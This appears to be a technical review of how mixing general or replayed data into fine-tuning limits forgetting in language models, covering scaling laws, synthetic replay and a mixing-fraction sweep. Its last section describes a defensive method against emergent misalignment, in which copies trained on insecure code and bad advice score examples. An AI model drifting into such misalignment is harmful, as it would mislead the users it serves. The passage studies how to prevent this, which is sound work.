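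These numbers somewhat overstate the protection. A base model has had no instruction tuning, so public instruction data teach it to answer test questions as well as preventing forgetting. A chat model like the one in the Verilog test has less to gain. Jiang and colleagues also applied the extra KL term to the domain text, not just the general data, after swapping the reference model's scores for the correct token and the token it scored highest.

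*Replay on Demand* (2026) used the pretraining corpus of NVIDIA's Nemotron as a substitute for Qwen3.5's, which is not public. Replay still greatly reduced forgetting on tasks. But a substitute makes drift harder to measure, because loss on the Nemotron corpus is a weaker indicator of the abilities that Qwen acquired from its own data. These results suggest that a public substitute is usually better than no general data, and that a KL penalty is a sensible precaution when the substitute differs much from the model's own data.

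### Answers from the reference model

A compromise is to take prompts from a public dataset and let the reference model write the answers. This provides a broad range of prompts with answers in the model's own style. Thinking Machines did this when it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. Training on the documents alone raised accuracy on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but cut the IFEval score from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the mix was chat data, with prompts from the public Tulu 3 dataset and answers from Qwen3-8B, the IFEval score was 79% and accuracy on the document questions was 36%. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well, so matching the model's own style mattered more than using a stronger model to write the answers.

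Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, generate the prompts too. Their method has three steps:

1. Show the base model two examples of an earlier task and have it write a new one.
2. Discard the answer, and have the latest fine-tuned model write another.
3. Group the results into clusters and keep examples near the centre of each.

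In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in turn, including summarising and translating, and scored the final model on all five by how closely its wording matched reference answers. Averaged over three task orders, the score was 19.0 without replaying earlier data, 50.3 with a random 10% of the real earlier data, and 52.2 with the same amount of synthetic data. Training on all five tasks at once gave 53.1.

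Synthetic examples may beat real ones because the model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them disturbs it less. A further test supports this explanation, since real prompts paired with the model's own answers also beat the fully real data. Skipping the second step made forgetting worse.

Training Alpaca-7B, a model tuned on general instructions, on the same five tasks reduced its MMLU accuracy from 41.0% to 34.1% without replay and to 37.1% with synthetic replay, about the same as with replay of real data. Wang, Ding and colleagues argue in *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs* that self-synthesised samples often fit the real tasks poorly and that their outputs are unstable.

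Bansal and Sanghavi found that reusing the target prompts as the source of general data works badly. Each prompt is then paired with both the reference model's answer and the desired one, which trains the model toward two different responses to the same input.

Answers that the model writes itself also contain its mistakes. If the aim is only to limit drift, this does little harm, because the model already made those mistakes. It matters more when someone fine-tunes repeatedly and each new model writes the replay data for the next, because later models are then trained to reproduce errors introduced in earlier rounds. Huang and colleagues also warn that generated examples may contain unsafe content.

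### Reconstructing the instruction data

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. A model given only the marker that opens a user's turn tends to write a plausible user request. Ding and Wang collected 100,000 requests this way to approximate the unpublished instruction data of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request. The same three models then scored all nine answers, and the one with the highest average score went into the dataset.

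They then fine-tuned Llama on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% general data, and compared their reconstructed set with eight public ones. The scores are averages over four general benchmarks:

| General data in the mix | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Llama before fine-tuning) | 39.00 |
| Reconstructed, best of nine answers from three models | 39.21 |
| Reconstructed, best of three answers from Llama | 39.06 |
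| Reconstructed, one unfiltered answer from Llama | 38.81 |
| Best public set (Evol-Instruct) | 38.81 |
| Worst public set (GenQA) | 35.91 |

The largest differences were in hard mathematics, where Llama originally scored 23.3. It kept that score with the reconstructed data but fell to between 15.4 and 22.3 with the public sets. Ding and Wang point out that the requests Llama wrote included many about mathematics, code and reasoning, which public sets tend to underrepresent.

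They conclude that mismatched general data make forgetting worse, but the comparison cannot establish this because it includes no model trained on the medical data alone. Some of the public sets may have reduced forgetting, but by less. The best public set also tied with Llama's unfiltered answers, so the small remaining advantage came from filtering and from stronger models, which can add to Llama's knowledge as well as preserve it. All of these results come from one model, and differences of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

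Marek and colleagues had avoided this method because developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's answers, which gives a chat model no direct training in writing user requests. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2 because its training data are public. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with the user marker, sampled a million texts, and looked for the closest match to each in the real instruction data. Many were near copies. In one, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question, its correct answer and its worked solution, but changed the wrong options.

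Generated data may contain material that the user has no right to reuse. Ding and Wang say that their method cannot extract exact training data and so raises no concern about copying, but Barbero and colleagues' results contradict that as a general claim. They found that another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, even repeated questions from its reinforcement learning word for word. Comparing strings of characters missed at least nine in ten of the copies, so a simple check for duplicates cannot rule out copying. Answers from a commercial model such as GPT-4 are also subject to that company's terms.

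The model also reproduced some training examples far more readily than others, especially those with many similar versions. Barbero and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 generated examples, and it matched the model trained on the real set on most benchmarks. However, it scored 50% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, while the model trained on the real set scored 66%, probably because too few of the generated examples covered that skill.

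### What unprompted text leaves out

Generating text from the start token alone avoids having to choose prompts. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that text generated this way reflects the pretraining data more directly than continuations of existing documents do. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems and found that mixing in such text limited forgetting more than real pretraining data did. A possible reason, based on the algebra above, is that a small model never fits its pretraining data exactly, so next-token training on the real text still shifts the model slightly, while training on its own text does not.

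Models differ in the kind of text they generate for replay. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced documents like those in its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues found near-zero forgetting, but they tested only knowledge, so their result doesn't show whether refusals or honesty were preserved. Bansal and Sanghavi's samples from a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often contained the word "Wait", which such models use to interrupt themselves. Replaying these samples during medical fine-tuning helped preserve the model's mathematical reasoning.

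Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, measured coverage on a larger scale, collecting 256,000 samples from 16 models given short neutral openings such as "Actually,". The topics were broad but uneven. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics in more than half of their samples and about law in less than 0.2%, though they are not necessarily worse than other models on legal tests. A replay set of 10,000 samples from these models would contain fewer than 20 about law, so it would do little to protect their legal skills.

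About 7% of the samples broke down into repetition, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. One repeated passage from a Llama model linked to a real person's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Anyone using this source should at least remove repetitive text and personal details, and check that the topics cover the abilities they want the model to keep.

Generating general data with vague prompts does not ensure that it covers a broad range of topics. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled 50 responses to each of eight open-ended prompts, and the instruction-tuned model chose from a narrower range of topics than its base model on all eight. A varied set of real prompts fills known gaps better.

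### Combining original and synthetic replay

Developers fine-tuning a fully open model can use both its original training data and text the model generates. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes fine-tuning NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model with published training data, to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer terminal. The mix included three kinds of general data: 15,000 examples from Nemotron's original instruction data, 8,200 new answers by Nemotron to public chat prompts, and about 2,000 of its reasoning traces. Together they made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the raw tokens, because the terminal sessions were long.

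Accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72% (on only 50 questions), and success on terminal tasks rose from 44% to 53%. The model kept its general abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 93.6% to 94.0%, and IFEval scores stayed level or rose slightly. The model also completed slightly fewer harmful tasks in a safety test. Drayson reports no version of the large model trained without replay, and the training also used LoRA and a low learning rate, so it is unclear how much the general data contributed to these results.

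Pilot runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model give better evidence about synthetic replay alone. Fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 88.7% to 86.1%, and adding the self-written chat answers raised it to 88.2%. Accuracy on GSM8K, however, fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without those answers and to 81.1% with them. Drayson changed other settings between runs, so this is not a controlled test, but the results fit the general pattern that replay preserves the skills its data covers. He added the original data because of the remaining gap in instruction following.

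### When the model has no room left

No source of general data can prevent forgetting if the model is too small to hold both the old and the new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter. At the upper estimate, a model with six million parameters can hold about three megabytes, however long it trains.

Researchers pretrained models of the same size mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes best use of a fixed computing budget, learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Such overtrained models reached the target loss on Spanish with a weak penalty but forgot a great deal, while a strong penalty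 preserved their English but kept them from reaching the target even after 100 passes through the data. Larger models pretrained to the same loss forgot less.

This matters because developers often train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, sometimes up to 60,000, so that they cost less to run. It is less clear when a model of practical size reaches its limit, because most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring it. The Llama model in the Verilog test evidently had enough spare capacity for 200,000 new examples.

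Where there is room for it, replay can also shorten training. Without replay, a low learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the steps needed to reach the same target loss. In the English and Spanish experiments, Marek and colleagues mixed in general text, which let them use a high learning rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting.

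## How much general data to add, and when

Bethune and colleagues wanted to know how little general data keeps the loss on web text from rising while a model trains on a small target set, and found that 1% prevents most forgetting. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, wanted a model to learn mathematics from a billion tokens of training without getting worse at other subjects. They got the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge with about 60% general data. The right mixing fraction $p$ depends on the aim, and also on the learning rate and how far the target data are from the pretraining text.

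### A scaling law for forgetting

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 12 domains, such as emails, court opinions and computer code. They used five sizes of target set, from 0.3 to 30 million tokens, and five values of $p$ (0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%), which makes 1,500 runs. From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out target text and measured its loss on general text. One formula fits the results:

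$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_{\text{before}}$ is the general loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct target tokens, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The other five letters are positive constants that differ by domain.

Forgetting grows with the target set size $D$ because a larger set takes longer to overfit, so the model trains for more steps before it reaches its best target loss and drifts further. A larger model (higher $N$) forgets less because it has more room for both old and new knowledge.

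General data enter the law through the factor $1+Bp$, which multiplies model size, so mixing reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger would. Bethune and colleagues explain this by supposing that a fraction $p$ of the parameters keeps serving general text, and is $B$ times as efficient at it because its features already suit that text. They did not measure this division, so it is safer to treat the factor as a convenient way to fit the data. They also tried a law in which forgetting falls with a power of $1-p$, but it fitted less well.

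Take DM Mathematics, a set of generated mathematics questions that looks very unlike web text. Its constants are $A = 389$, $B = 9{,}135$, $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.44$ and $E = 0.06$. For a model with 334 million parameters, 3 million target tokens and no general data, the middle term is

$$\frac{389 \times (3 \times 10^6)^{0.44}}{(3.34 \times 10^8)^{0.74}} \approx 0.136.$$

With $p$ = 1%, the factor $1+Bp$ is about 92, and $92^{0.74}$ is about 28. The middle term falls to 0.005, as if the model had 31 billion parameters. The same calculation for the other fractions gives:

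| $p$ | Middle term divided by | Middle term | Total rise in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.196 |
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 0.024 | 0.084 |
| 0.5% | 17 | 0.008 | 0.068 |
| 1% | 28 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 93 | 0.001 | 0.061 |

Even one general sequence in a thousand removes more than half of the rise. Beyond 0.5%, almost all of the remaining rise is the constant $E$, which general data cannot reduce. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at one hundredth of the peak rate, and fine-tuning ran at a constant one thirtieth, about three times higher. Raising the rate again undoes some of the benefit of lowering it, and would do so even if the model trained only on its pretraining text. $E$ is between 0.05 and 0.06 in all 12 domains, which is what we would expect if it came from the schedule and not the target data. If general loss settles slightly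 above its original value, a lower or decaying learning rate is therefore worth trying before adding more general data.

The law is not precise enough for choosing between 1% and 5% here. Its average error is 0.49% of the total loss, which would be about 0.015 on a loss of 3. That is several times the difference between the last two rows of the table.

DM Mathematics is also the domain where mixing helps most. With the constants for the other eleven domains, 1% general data shrinks the middle term by a factor of 2 (Wikipedia) to 9 (European Parliament debates). Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so there is less forgetting to prevent. Its middle term is only 0.03 without mixing, for the same model and amount of target data.

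Such a law can predict the results of large fine-tuning runs from small ones. Bethune and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 334 million parameters and target sets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the general loss of the two larger models when fine-tuned on the two larger target sets, with an average error of 0.83%. The largest of the small runs took under half an hour on four GPUs, while the largest run overall took up to seven hours on eight.

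### When the general data run out

At $p$ = 1%, fine-tuning uses very little general text. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs, the model reached its best target loss after about 1,800 steps of 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. One percent of those tokens is about 600,000.

They then deliberately limited the supply of general data, using their smallest model, scientific papers as target data, and pools of 32,000 to 3.2 million general tokens. Fine-tuning was short when the target set was small, and even a small pool worked as well as a large one. With a large target set, training lasted longer and the model saw the same general passages many times (a pool of 32,000 tokens would repeat about 18 times in a run of 1,800 steps). The model began to overfit those passages, and its loss on fresh general text rose.

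A low mixing fraction thus does not excuse a narrow pool. The number of general tokens that a run needs is

$$\text{general tokens} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{target tokens seen, counting repeats}.$$

For 3 million target tokens and four passes, the mix needs about 120,000 general tokens at $p$ = 1% and 4 million at 25%. Public text can easily supply either amount, but there may not be enough hand-written instruction data or records of how a model behaves in rare situations.

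### Mixing to improve the target task

Bethune and colleagues found that $p$ had little effect on the target loss, and their law for that loss omits it. Adding general text did help slightly in some cases. With 900,000 tokens of Enron emails, for example, the target loss first fell and then rose as they added more. Kotha and Liang studied this benefit directly, using much larger fractions of general text.

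The researchers gave a model with 150 million parameters a budget of 4 billion training tokens, almost all of it web text, with only 4 million distinct target tokens. They first tuned ordinary fine-tuning carefully, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data, which could reach 64 without harm. Then they mixed web text into the fine-tuning stage and shortened pretraining by the number of steps this added, so mixing required no extra computation.

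To express the gains as equivalent amounts of target data, they trained reference models on 4 to 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve of loss against the amount of target data. The gain was largest for instructions (the Flan collection), at the 1.87 times mentioned in the first section, and was 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

These multiples seem larger than the small effects that Bethune and colleagues saw, but the two may be compatible because loss falls slowly as target data grow. In their law for the target loss, the part that more data can reduce is proportional to $D^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ = 0.05 for court opinions, so 1.87 times as much data lowers this part by only 3%. A change that looks negligible on a plot of losses can therefore match the effect of much more target data, which is valuable to someone who pays experts to write each example.

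Bethune and colleagues tested fractions up to 5%, while Kotha and Liang tested non-zero fractions of 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%. Neither paper tested fractions between 5% and 25%, where many people would start.

Kotha and Liang also tested 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two tasks that were probably rare in Llama's training:

- **Web navigation.** They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on human demonstrations of tasks on websites. Accuracy was 32.9% without general data, and mixing in public instruction data raised it by up to 4.5%. Adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset helped less, although these look much closer to the task.
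- **Basque.** They trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, with a public web corpus standing in for Llama's unpublished data. Accuracy on a Basque test of common-sense reasoning rose by up to 2%, and a wide range of fractions gave some benefit.

If general data makes up a fraction $p$ of the training mix, the model needs $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps to see every target example as often as before: 1.01 times as many at 1%, twice as many at 50% and eight times as many at 87.5%. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable because fine-tuning usually takes little compute. That is true for a few thousand demonstrations but less so for 200 million tokens.

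They offer two explanations for the gains. One is overfitting, which their regression model illustrates (see the section on bias and variance). The other is a spike in training loss during the first steps of fine-tuning, which general data made slightly smaller. They could not determine whether the spike does lasting harm.

### Estimating a share from curvature

A sweep over $p$ requires a training run for each value. Kalra and colleagues propose a measurement that takes a few forward passes and no training.

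Suppose that a mixed batch of general and target data gives the update direction $\Delta$, and that the model takes a step of size $\eta$ along it. For small steps, the general loss changes as follows:

$$L_{\text{general}}(\theta - \eta\Delta) \approx L_{\text{general}}(\theta) - \eta\,\Delta^{\top}g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the general loss and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The first change lowers the loss if the update partly agrees with $g$, and the second raises it where the loss curves upwards. The general loss rises overall once $\eta$ exceeds

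$$\eta_c = \frac{2\,\Delta^{\top}g}{\Delta^{\top}H\Delta}.$$

Putting more general data in the batch turns $\Delta$ towards $g$, which makes the numerator larger and allows bigger steps.

Kalra and colleagues find $\eta_c$ without computing $H$. They take the update direction from one batch, double the step size until the loss rises, and then narrow down the threshold by bisection. This takes five or six loss evaluations. Repeating the search with different mixes and test losses shows which ability each mix endangers first.

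They applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, mixing mathematics with general text from the model's own pretraining data. When the batch was mostly mathematics, the threshold for general text was about a tenth of the thresholds for other tasks, so performance on general text was by far the easiest to harm. Adding general text raised that threshold, but when the batch was almost entirely general text, the thresholds for mathematics and MMLU began to fall. The thresholds crossed at about 70% general text, the mix that allowed the largest training step without harming any of the tasks.

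Kalra and colleagues checked this by training the model on a billion tokens with various fractions of general text and learning rates. GSM8K scores were highest with little general text and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered MMLU scores. The best compromise was about 60% general text with a learning rate of 0.00003. The curvature method also suggests 60% for the corresponding stage of OLMo-2's original training, where its developers used about 50%.

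The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one kind of target data, and the method covers only the first step. The crossing point is the share of general data that permits the highest learning rate, so someone willing to train more slowly could use less. The method is most useful for deciding where to begin a sweep.

### Share of the data and share of the loss

Some of the disagreement over the right fraction is only a difference in accounting. If a share $s$ of the examples is general and each general example has $w$ times the weight of a target example, the general data's share of the loss is

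$$p_{\text{loss}} = \frac{s\,w}{s\,w + (1-s)}.$$

In the ordinary case, $w = 1$ and the two shares are equal. If the code instead averages each dataset's loss separately and applies a penalty weight $\lambda$ to the general loss, the general share of the loss is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, regardless of batch size.

Marek and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$, which makes that share 10/11, or about 0.91. But because their general batches were smaller, only 20% of the examples were general by default, and each counted 40 times as much as a target example. One could truthfully describe the same run as using 20% or 91% general data.

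Changing the number of general examples in a batch also has a different effect from changing their loss weight. If general data should supply half of the loss in a batch of 100 examples, the batch can include 50 general examples with weight 1, or 10 with weight 9. The average gradient is the same, but averaging over 10 general examples instead of 50 makes the standard deviation of their contribution about 2.2 times as large. In exchange, the second batch has room for 90 target examples instead of 50.

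In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared weighting the loss with changing the data proportions in pretraining. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss on the same data raised GSM8K accuracy from 27.7% to 38.6% and MMLU accuracy from 31.4% to 32.3%. Changing the data proportions had mostly raised one score while lowering the other. Higher loss weights kept improving mathematics but eventually lowered MMLU accuracy.

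General data are usually the smaller part of a fine-tuning mix, so the analogous approach is to keep their share small and increase their weight. Nobody has shown that this improves both general and target-task performance in fine-tuning as it did in pretraining, but it is an easy second setting to try when a larger share of general data would crowd out the target task.

Li and colleagues also give a rule that sets the weights automatically, making each proportional to one over the square root of that dataset's current loss. The rule worked well in their pretraining runs, but it could backfire in fine-tuning because the loss on a small target set falls towards zero as the model memorises the examples, and the rule would then give those examples more and more weight.

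### Distance, learning rate and scarcity

The same fraction of general data limits drift much less when the new data are very different and training is long. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 405-million-parameter model trained first on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection, and then on either 300 billion tokens of another English corpus or 200 billion tokens of German. General data replaced some of the new data, so all runs for a given corpus were the same length. The loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the second stage.

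| $p$ | Rise in Pile loss, new English text | Loss on new English text | Rise in Pile loss, German | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 2.54 | 0.07 | 1.22 |

With 1% general data, the model trained on German still forgot more than twice as much as the model trained on new English text with no general data. For their final models, the researchers chose 5% general data for English and 25% for German. At 50%, forgetting nearly disappeared in both cases, but the loss rose by 0.11 on German and by only 0.04 on the new English text. A distant domain therefore needs more general data, and adding it also hurts performance on that domain more. Kotha and Liang saw a similar effect with code, which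 they deliberately excluded from their web corpus. They could mix in less general text before performance suffered on code than on mathematics or instructions.

These runs were thousands of times longer than typical fine-tuning, so the table is a poor guide to the exact fraction to use when fine-tuning on a few million tokens. It does show why the fractions recommended for continued pretraining tend to be higher than 1%. In their survey of that literature, Chen and colleagues report that mixing in 5–15% of earlier data consistently preserved general abilities, though the best ratio varied with the task and the model.

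The amount of general data needed also depends on the learning rate. In the same experiments on English and German, a higher peak rate made the model learn the new data better but forget more of the old. The model forgot least when the rate was held at its final pretraining value, a tenth of the peak. Bethune and colleagues' 1% figure comes from runs that used a low rate and stopped as soon as the target loss reached its minimum. It may well be too small for a run at ten times that rate.

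More target data means longer training and more forgetting, which calls for a larger fraction of general data. But it also reduces overfitting, so general data help less on the target task. In Kotha and Liang's Basque experiments, mixing improved loss less as the target data grew from 40 to 200 million tokens, although the gain in test accuracy remained.

The available computation can also limit how much general data to add. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports training models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. The researchers added general data on top of the new data, so making it 50% of the mix doubled the computation per step. Raising the share of general data to 25% was a better use of extra computation than enlarging the model, but raising it further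 to 50% was a worse one. This comparison matters to a company that trains its own models, but hardly at all to someone fine-tuning a model of fixed size.

### Constant mixing and separate stages

The simplest schedule is to put general data in every batch at a constant fraction. An alternative is to fine-tune on target data alone and repair the damage afterwards with a stage of general data. Li and colleagues' pretraining experiments suggest that this would work badly. They gave three models exactly the same 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, in different orders:

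| Order | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then mathematics | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Mathematics, then knowledge | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Both throughout | 31.4% | 27.7% |

The model trained last on general knowledge lost nearly all of its mathematical ability, and its score fell 17.7 points from the end of the first stage. In fine-tuning, a final stage of general data could erase the target skill in the same way.

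A schedule can also respond to what the model has forgotten. *MSSR* (2026), which proposes a replay method for fine-tuning, divides earlier work into fixed and dynamic schedules. Fixed schedules insert general batches at regular intervals, while dynamic ones adjust the amount according to validation accuracy or training loss. Dynamic schedules preserve more of the model's earlier abilities but require frequent evaluations. For a single fine-tuning run of a few hours, constant mixing is the sensible default.

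General data should be included from the first batch. Kotha and Liang's loss spike and the bound on forgetting from Prashant and colleagues (in the first section) both suggest that the early steps are the most dangerous. Raising the learning rate gradually reduces early forgetting, but only temporarily. In the English and German experiments, models with warm-ups of different lengths had forgotten similar amounts after 50 billion tokens.

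### Showing the model target data earlier

Developers who control pretraining can also move some of the target data into it. Kotha and Liang compared several schedules. They first replaced separate fine-tuning with one continuous run that placed the target data at the end. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell sharply over the last 10%. This change alone greatly improved data efficiency. They then added general data to the final stage, or moved part of the target data into the earlier one.

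| Target data | Continuous run, compared with separate fine-tuning | Adding general data at the end | Also moving target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.77× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| Mathematics | 6.37× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code | 9.92× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

The last two columns are relative to the plain continuous run. Moving target data earlier more than doubled the gain from mixing for instructions but added nothing for code. When three quarters of the code was already in the earlier stage, mixing in general data at the end no longer helped and could do harm. General data are therefore most useful when pretraining has left out the target domain, which is the usual reason for fine-tuning.

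Few people can repeat pretraining, but much of the gain in the first column probably comes from not restarting the optimiser and not raising a learning rate that has already fallen. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to publish the checkpoint from just before the final fall in the learning rate, with the optimiser state, as a better starting point for fine-tuning.

Early exposure to a skill's training data also affects how well the skill survives later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. For example, a model with 135 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, then a music dataset, then 200 million tokens of chemistry. Some models also saw part or all of the music data once during the first stage, mixed into the web text.

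Early exposure to music data made almost no difference to the loss on music at the end of the music stage. After the chemistry stage, however, models pretrained on more music data had forgotten less, a benefit that a test straight after fine-tuning would have missed. The researchers found the same benefit in all four task sequences they tried, including two where the middle stage taught the model to follow instructions, and a similar benefit in a model with a billion parameters.

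The models with early exposure had trained on more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model trained on each music example exactly once, either in the web text or in the music stage. Moving examples into pretraining raised the loss immediately after the music stage but lowered it after the chemistry stage, so the best split depends on whether anyone will train the model again.

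Their explanation relies on a simplified network with two linear layers, which learns strong patterns first and barely learns weak ones. If pretraining contains no music, the network finishes it without any features specific to music, and in this model the next stage cannot create them. That stage has to adapt features that other tasks share, and training on chemistry then overwrites them. A small amount of music in pretraining is enough to create separate features, which training on chemistry does not overwrite. Real networks can form new features during fine-tuning, so the proof shows one possible mechanism, not a strict limit.

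Mixing 1% web text into the middle stage, whether music or instruction data, also helped the smaller models. After the final stage, they retained more of what they had learned in the middle one, and this benefit added to that of early exposure. In the billion-parameter model, mixing had a weaker effect on later retention but still protected general knowledge. *Mix Early, Forget Less* describes the same pattern, with gains from including a few percent of relevant data in pretraining and further gains from replay.

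### How to sweep the mixing fraction

A sweep of about a dozen short runs will usually find a good fraction of general data for a new model and dataset. Published fractions are unlikely to be right for them.

1. **Decide what may get worse, and by how much.** Set aside held-out target examples, some general text and a few tests of the skills and conduct that matter. Choose the tolerances before looking at results, for instance a rise of 0.02 in general loss or a fall of one point on a benchmark.
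2. **Fix the amount of target training.** Give every run the same number of passes over the target data and let its length grow by $1/(1-p)$. If total length is fixed instead, runs with more general data see less target data, and the sweep mixes up two effects.
3. **Start with a coarse grid.** Try 0, 1%, 5%, 25% and 50%, each with two or three learning rates. Add 75% if the target set is tiny and the aim is to improve the target task. Do not skip $p = 0$, which is the baseline for all the other runs. Count tokens as well as examples, and record how often the general data repeat.
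4. **Compare runs at their best.** Save checkpoints and take the one with the lowest held-out target loss from each run. Then plot target loss against general loss. A run that is worse on both than some other run is out of contention.
5. **Pick the smallest fraction within the tolerances.** If larger fractions also improve the target task, go up until that gain stops or the extra steps cost too much. Repeat the chosen setting and its neighbours with different random seeds, since differences between nearby fractions are often no larger than chance.
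6. **Use a smaller model for the first pass if the final one is expensive.** Kotha and Liang found similar benefits from mixing when they increased model size up to fourfold. The smaller model will forget more, however, so use it to rule out fractions and run the last two or three candidates at full size.
7. **Change something else when the curve goes flat.** If general loss stops falling as $p$ rises but is still too high, lower the learning rate or let it decay to zero. If the target task suffers before forgetting is under control, keep the share of general examples where it is and raise their weight in the loss.

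## Selecting general examples by how far fine-tuning changes the model's predictions

Narrow fine-tuning changes some abilities more than others. For example, training on Python exercises might change how a model solves word problems but not what it knows about geography. A random sample of general data covers both, so some of it protects behaviour that was not at risk. If we knew in advance on which examples fine-tuning would most change the model's predictions, selecting those could protect more behaviour with the same number of examples.

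One way to select general examples is to score each candidate by how far the reference model's predictions on it differ from those of a copy that has already drifted. The copy can come from training on harmful data or from a trial run on the target data. Other methods save compute by estimating forgetting from each example's past losses instead of using a drifted copy.

### The perplexity gap

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, designed their score for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an API. A customer's data can look harmless and still cause emergent misalignment. The company therefore wants a small set of general examples that it can add to any customer's data. The method has four steps:

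1. Fine-tune $K$ copies of the model on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment.
2. Take a pool of ordinary requests with answers. For each pair, compute the average loss per token of the answer, given the request, under the aligned reference model and under each misaligned copy.
3. Average the $K$ misaligned losses, subtract the reference model's loss, and divide by the reference model's loss plus a small constant $\varepsilon$.
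4. Rank the pairs and add the highest-scoring ones to the target data.

In symbols, the score is

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon}.$$

A high score means the misaligned copies assign a much lower probability to a good answer than the reference model does. Training on that answer therefore works against the change that made them misaligned.

Averaging over several copies matters because each copy learns the subject of its training data as well as the harmful behaviour. A copy trained on harmful medical advice may have a higher loss on legal text because it has specialised in medicine. The experiments used four harmful datasets (insecure code, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice). To simulate a company that has never seen the customer's data, the researchers scored candidate examples for each dataset using only copies trained on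 the other three.

Kaczér and colleagues adapted the score from a method that Moore and Lewis published in 2010 for choosing training text. Moore and Lewis wanted sentences from a large general collection that resembled a small specialised one, so they trained one language model on each kind of text and ranked the sentences by the difference in loss between the two models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a difference in loss is the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities, hence the name "perplexity gap". Kaczér and colleagues reverse the aim and select text that the specialised models predict badly.

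### Why short answers and refusals distort the score

This example uses two invented candidates and three misaligned copies. The first candidate is a 100-token answer about settling a dispute with a neighbour. The second is the answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, which we treat as one token.

| | Neighbour dispute | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's loss | 1.20 | 0.02 |
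| Misaligned copies' losses | 1.35, 1.50, 1.65 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 |
| Average gap | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Score with $\varepsilon = 0$ | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Score with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Score with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.18 | 0.12 |

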